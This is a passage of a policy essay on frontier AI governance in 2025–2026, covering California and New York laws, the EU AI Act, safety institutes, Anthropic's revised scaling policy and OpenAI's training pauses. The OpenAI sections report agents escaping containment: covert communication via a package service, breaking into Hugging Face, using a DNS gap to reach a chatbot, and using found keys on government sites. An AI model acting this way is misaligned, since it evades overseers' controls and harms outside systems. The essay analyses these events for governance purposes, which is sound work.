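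Some of the law concerns loss of control, the danger that alignment researchers worry about most. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The law also counts it as a critical incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

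But SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, along with the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the Board of Frontier Models. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of what SB 1047 could have imposed on a company that spent $1 billion on computing. SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's letter of July 2024 than to the bill Newsom vetoed. Companies write their own plans, the state mainly enforces honesty about them, and the 15-day reporting deadline is the one Anthropic had asked for. But SB 53 omits the liability that Anthropic offered in return, which was supposed to make companies write good plans.

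New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened after the legislature passed it. Legislators Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored the act, and Encode also worked on it. The version passed in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing and, as Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) explains, prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed what City & State New York (2025) called "a complete rewrite". Legislative leaders won some concessions, and she signed the act that December after they agreed to amend it to follow California's law. By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, while continuing to ask for a federal law.

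The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It no longer includes the ban on deployment, and National Law Review notes that the penalties are lower. New York is still stricter than California in two ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and MLex's *New York governor signs AI transparency legislation into law* (2025) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that will assess large developers and publish annual reports.

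In both states, safety advocates backed bills that would have let the government forbid a release, but governors and companies removed that power. The final laws therefore contain much less than the advocates wanted, and someone who read only those laws might conclude that the advocates care mostly about paperwork.

### Brussels, London and the US institute

The European Commission designed its 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly around particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The Future of Life Institute was among those who pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose models too. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation, but the final Act kept binding rules.

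The final 2024 act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which partly addresses Newsom's first objection. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Under the act's timetable, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2026.

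A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups on risk. Its safety chapter requires companies to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

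Britain chose to build an institution before writing an AI law. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The British government also turned its taskforce on advanced models into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own institute within its standards agency. In 2024 the Department of Commerce made the alignment researcher Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

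The institutes test frontier models, so governments do not have to rely only on the companies' claims. Vallor and Luger had worried about such a technical emphasis when the British taskforce was recruiting. The more serious weakness is that neither institute had the legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so a company that disliked the results could ignore them or stop cooperating.

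### Washington in 2026

The federal government at first opposed the state laws. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order* (2026).

Six months later the administration was supervising model releases itself. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government their best models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump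 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the arrangement.

Both sides of the regulation debate had meanwhile begun spending on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger rules.

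Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and the pro-safety ones well, although AI seemed to have decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The candidates had talked mainly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots rather than loss of control, so Congress may want to regulate different problems from the ones safety groups have spent years drafting rules for.

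### Is this governance a technical fix?

Brian Chen (2023) warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that such laws might make things worse for the people AI already harms. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. He feared that calls for safety would turn a political conflict into an administrative one, in which governments would require standards, audits and evaluations but do nothing about the surveillance and weakening of workers that, in his view, make AI profitable.

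Chen drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights policy under President Truman. The administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless" mob violence. This implied that lawful state violence was acceptable, so reformers modernised the police and argued about whether officials followed correct procedure. Chen thought activists might likewise be left with nothing to contest except how well companies carry out their audits.

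Sorting the provisions of the two Californian bills gives a rough test of the claim that this kind of governance is technical.

| Provision | Kind | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Technical | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test for the heaviest duties |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Technical | Required before release | Company describes its method and summarises results |
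| Ability to shut down | Technical | Required before training | Not required |
| Security of the model | Technical | Required before training | Company describes its practices |
| Published safety plan | Institutional | Required | Required |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Institutional | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Institutional | Yearly | Not required |
| Incident reports | Institutional | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
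| Whistleblower protection | Institutional | Yes, even if no law is broken | Yes, for violations and serious dangers from catastrophic risk |
| Penalties | Institutional | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public oversight | Institutional | New board and an existing agency | Existing emergency office receives reports |

Most of these provisions specify who must tell what to whom, and the consequences of not doing so. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test. The bills are meant to get companies to follow good safety practices (the *q* of the earlier formula), and people who thought such practices would spread by themselves would have no reason to lobby for the bills.

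Still, the institutional provisions depend on the technical ones more than a count of provisions shows. A ban on releasing a model at "unreasonable risk" only works if somebody can tell how risky the model is. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the auditor, the attorney general and the public are all falsely reassured. Whistleblower protection depends less on testing, because an employee may notice that managers are ignoring a problem even when the test results look fine. The bills also don't rule out a form of solutionism in which somebody thinks the technical methods are basically sufficient and sees the law as a way to make careless companies adopt them. The employees' statement in support of SB 1047 is compatible with that view.

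The complaint about experts, which Pi also makes, has some merit too. SB 1047 reserved seven of the nine seats on its board for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics, and specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and none for workers or consumers. Compulsory audits would also have created business for evaluation companies. Hendrycks had a stake in one, which he said in the summer of 2024 he would give up.

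But elected legislators rewrote the bill in public, as the June committee analysis shows, so experts did not control what happened to it. An early draft let developers exempt a model by certifying, before training it, that it had no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that this was impossible, since there would be nothing to test. The committee responded by abolishing the exemption, so every covered model fell under the rules. The draft had also told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this only obliged them to try, and turned it into a prohibition. It also made outside audits compulsory.

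Chen's criticism of what the bills left out is better supported. Apart from a plan for a public computing cluster, which both Californian bills included, they did little about who owns AI or who profits from it. They also gave the public no way to reject a technology that is safe but unwanted. The committee reassured companies that SB 1047 did not ban AI above any level of computing. The EU's act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but those bans are not part of its rules for general-purpose models. Of the American proposals, only the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence includes the option of not building a technology, and it came from progressive politicians.

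The drafters may have seen these gaps, though, and left them for political reasons. The governor vetoed even the narrower SB 1047, and a bill that also covered ownership and labour would have drawn more opposition. The talk of safety also did not exclude the groups Chen wanted to protect, since unions campaigned for both Californian bills.

The federal arrangement of 2026 comes closer to the expert rule that he and Pi describe. Officials can keep a model off the market, as the state could have done in extreme cases under SB 1047, but they have published no criteria and withhold information about how they decide. The board proposed in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would also have been full of experts, but legislators would have chosen four of its members and the state senate would have had to confirm the other five.

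## What laboratories and their employees do when technical safety falls short

California and New York now let AI companies write their own safety plans, so a lot depends on what a company does when its plan becomes inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that choice in 2026, and their conduct is good evidence about executives and some evidence about employees who were willing to sign a statement or talk to a reporter.

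### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is less blunt: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for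 halting development as a common feature of these policies.

A promise like this makes not building a model, at least temporarily, an option under a company's own rules. But the company has to be able to tell when a model has crossed a line and to build the safeguards by itself, and by February 2026 Anthropic doubted both.

Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example when it explained its change of policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic took the precautions anyway, from May 2025, but it could hardly persuade governments and rivals with evidence that it found inconclusive itself. It also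 cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but they had moved towards prioritising competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

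Anthropic did keep some promises to delay its most capable models, but they depend on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
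| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promised delay |

The last situation is the most dangerous, and Anthropic seems to expect it. Anthropic's defence is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

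An example with invented numbers illustrates what this defence requires. Suppose four careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful fifth has a 1% chance, all independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁴, or about 8.7%. If the careful developer drops out and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Leaving therefore lowers the risk, unless the careful developer makes the others safer by enough when it stays. If its presence lowers each of the others' chances from 2% to 1.75%, the overall risk is about the same whether it stays or leaves.

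Anthropic has some evidence of this kind of influence, since its rivals copied its framework. But a strong competitor also gives rivals a reason to hurry, which raises their risk. Anthropic published no estimate of either effect and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the rest continue, "has not yet arisen".

Under the new policy, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it. It wrote that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern every frontier developer and decide whose safety arguments were good enough. This suggests that Anthropic did not think its own engineering would be sufficient.

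### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability to have adequate safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

The first pause followed the July hacking incident involving Hugging Face. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the agents wrote files to an internal service for storing software packages to communicate with other agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They also reached the internet through this service. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face to look for models and data that might help them complete the test.

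Around the same time, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both developments as reasons for caution. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Altman wrote that the whole field would need to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

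Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards. By 11 September, heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The August pause gave OpenAI time to work on safeguards, but it delayed the release of a model with these abilities by weeks at most.

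In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent learning to search was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, five times the delay that Carlucci and colleagues discussed.

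OpenAI admitted that its safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that "the model could not access the live internet", according to a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until 1 October. OpenAI announced this hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to get public data from the Department of Education, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

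OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the escape happened. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI did so even though the training already penalised such escapes, and that it planned a new run with more measures to align the model. The newspaper also says Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models reached outside systems during tests.

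### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI no longer lets frontier models use the live internet during training (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the other safeguards in the new system. Three layers of isolation surround a model in training, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the run stops automatically. A central "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include an off switch.

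These changes address the September delay fairly directly. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the faster switch would not have helped much while people were still deciding what to do. The automatic stop matters more, provided the monitor detects the breach.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, OpenAI concedes that at the present state of research it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. In 2023, the company had set out to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. But the isolation and monitoring it uses to make up for unreliable alignment are also technical, so someone could accept this part of the document and still believe that enough engineering would make advanced AI safe.

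Other changes concern who decides whether work on a model continues. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats a full safety case of the kind used in aviation as a goal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders can now see more of what OpenAI does, but its leaders and board still decide whether training continues.

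### What 1,171 employees asked for

On 28 July, between the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first announcement of a pause, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

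Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. The statement's website later listed 1,171. Team Human's figure of more than 1,300 probably includes people who signed after that. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several Anthropic co-founders. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

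Nobody has published a count of the signatories who work on safety. Among the first twenty names on the website, three have job titles that mention safety, alignment or interpretability: Anca Dragan at Google, Chris Olah at Anthropic and Summer Yue at Meta. Leike also works on safety, though his entry gives only his employer, so the total is at least four of the twenty. The list begins with senior people, so that share may not be representative of the other 1,151 signatories.

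The signatories' comments are better evidence of what they believe than the number of signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would buy time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, thought that AI's benefits depend on understanding how large groups of people use it together, which takes time. His view is close to Lazar and Nelson's. None of the three seems to think a better training method would be enough to resolve their concerns.

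Still, the signatories asked for much less than a halt. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or commit their employers to anything, and they did not specify what level of capability should trigger a slowdown or who would have the authority to impose one. Their request resembles the "off-switch" that MIRI asked for in 2024. They discussed only the speed of development, and Pi would point out that people who ask for a way to control the pace have already accepted where development is heading.

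### Slowing down together

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

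Less than a week later, on 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the subscribers alleged the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, and agreements to hold back a product are suspect for much the same reason, since both harm customers. Each company may decide on its own to slow down. Speaking in favour of a slowdown is not normally enough to prove an agreement, so the subscribers may find their case hard to win, but the legal threat alone could discourage companies from discussing details. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks.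 Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

If a company achieves nothing by stopping alone, as Anthropic argued in February, and the lawsuit means that stopping together may be illegal, only governments can arrange a slowdown. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". But President Trump, who had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI's dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

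### Doubts about release, and about Anthropic

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Axios did not say how many employees held these views, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may be the most alarmed. Even so, the report shows that some people inside the laboratories seriously consider not building, an option critics say their field never considers.

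Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic answered that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and it is right. At OpenAI, a model that staff use outside the isolated research environment can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. If the model is misaligned, it could interfere with the systems that build its successor. Even an aligned model would give a few executives abilities that nobody else has, a danger that worried many leaders at the Summit on Existential Security.

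The Center for AI Safety organised a more public attack, a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral pause commitments. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark among the signatories. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

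The signatories can't all have had the same reason for signing, because they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. But the safety researchers' signatures are evidence against the strong version of the claim. Anthropic does a great deal of alignment research, and people who thought such research was sufficient would presumably judge the company by the quality of that work, but these critics judged it by its part in the race.

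Anthropic had already answered the accusation about pausing by arguing in its policy that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. The accusation about self-improving AI is harder to answer. The February policy set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the February policy, a company at that point should have much better security, records of all its critical development work, systematic tests of alignment and at least one outside reviewer, but Anthropic did not promise to stop.

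### Knowing and acting

All this suggests, but does not prove, that the companies know technology is not enough. They have said so even though it hurt their reputations somewhat, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger in a filing to investors. The AI Now Institute has argued that talk of dangerous power also advertises the product. That could explain a warning about superintelligence, but it is a weaker explanation for OpenAI discarding a training run.

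A less flattering reading is that the companies have kept racing and asked others to end the race. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks and eleven days, respectively, and it resumed after repairing its containment. No company treated the lack of an international agreement or public consent as a reason to stop. The employees' statement and Amodei's appeal both depend on others to act.

Both readings can be true, because a company may understand a collective problem well and still do what competition rewards. That is a different fault from solutionism, and telling executives that safety is social and political won't fix it.

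A company that is serious about its appeals could promise to stop training more powerful models if named rivals also stopped and inspectors could check. It would give up little if the rivals refused, and Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would not apply. The promises Anthropic kept in February also depend on what its competitors do, but they commit Anthropic to matching competitors' safeguards, not to joining them in a halt. The antitrust suit has made this kind of public offer riskier, which is a good argument for Amodei's waiver, though a company that would rather not make the offer could also use the risk as a convenient excuse.
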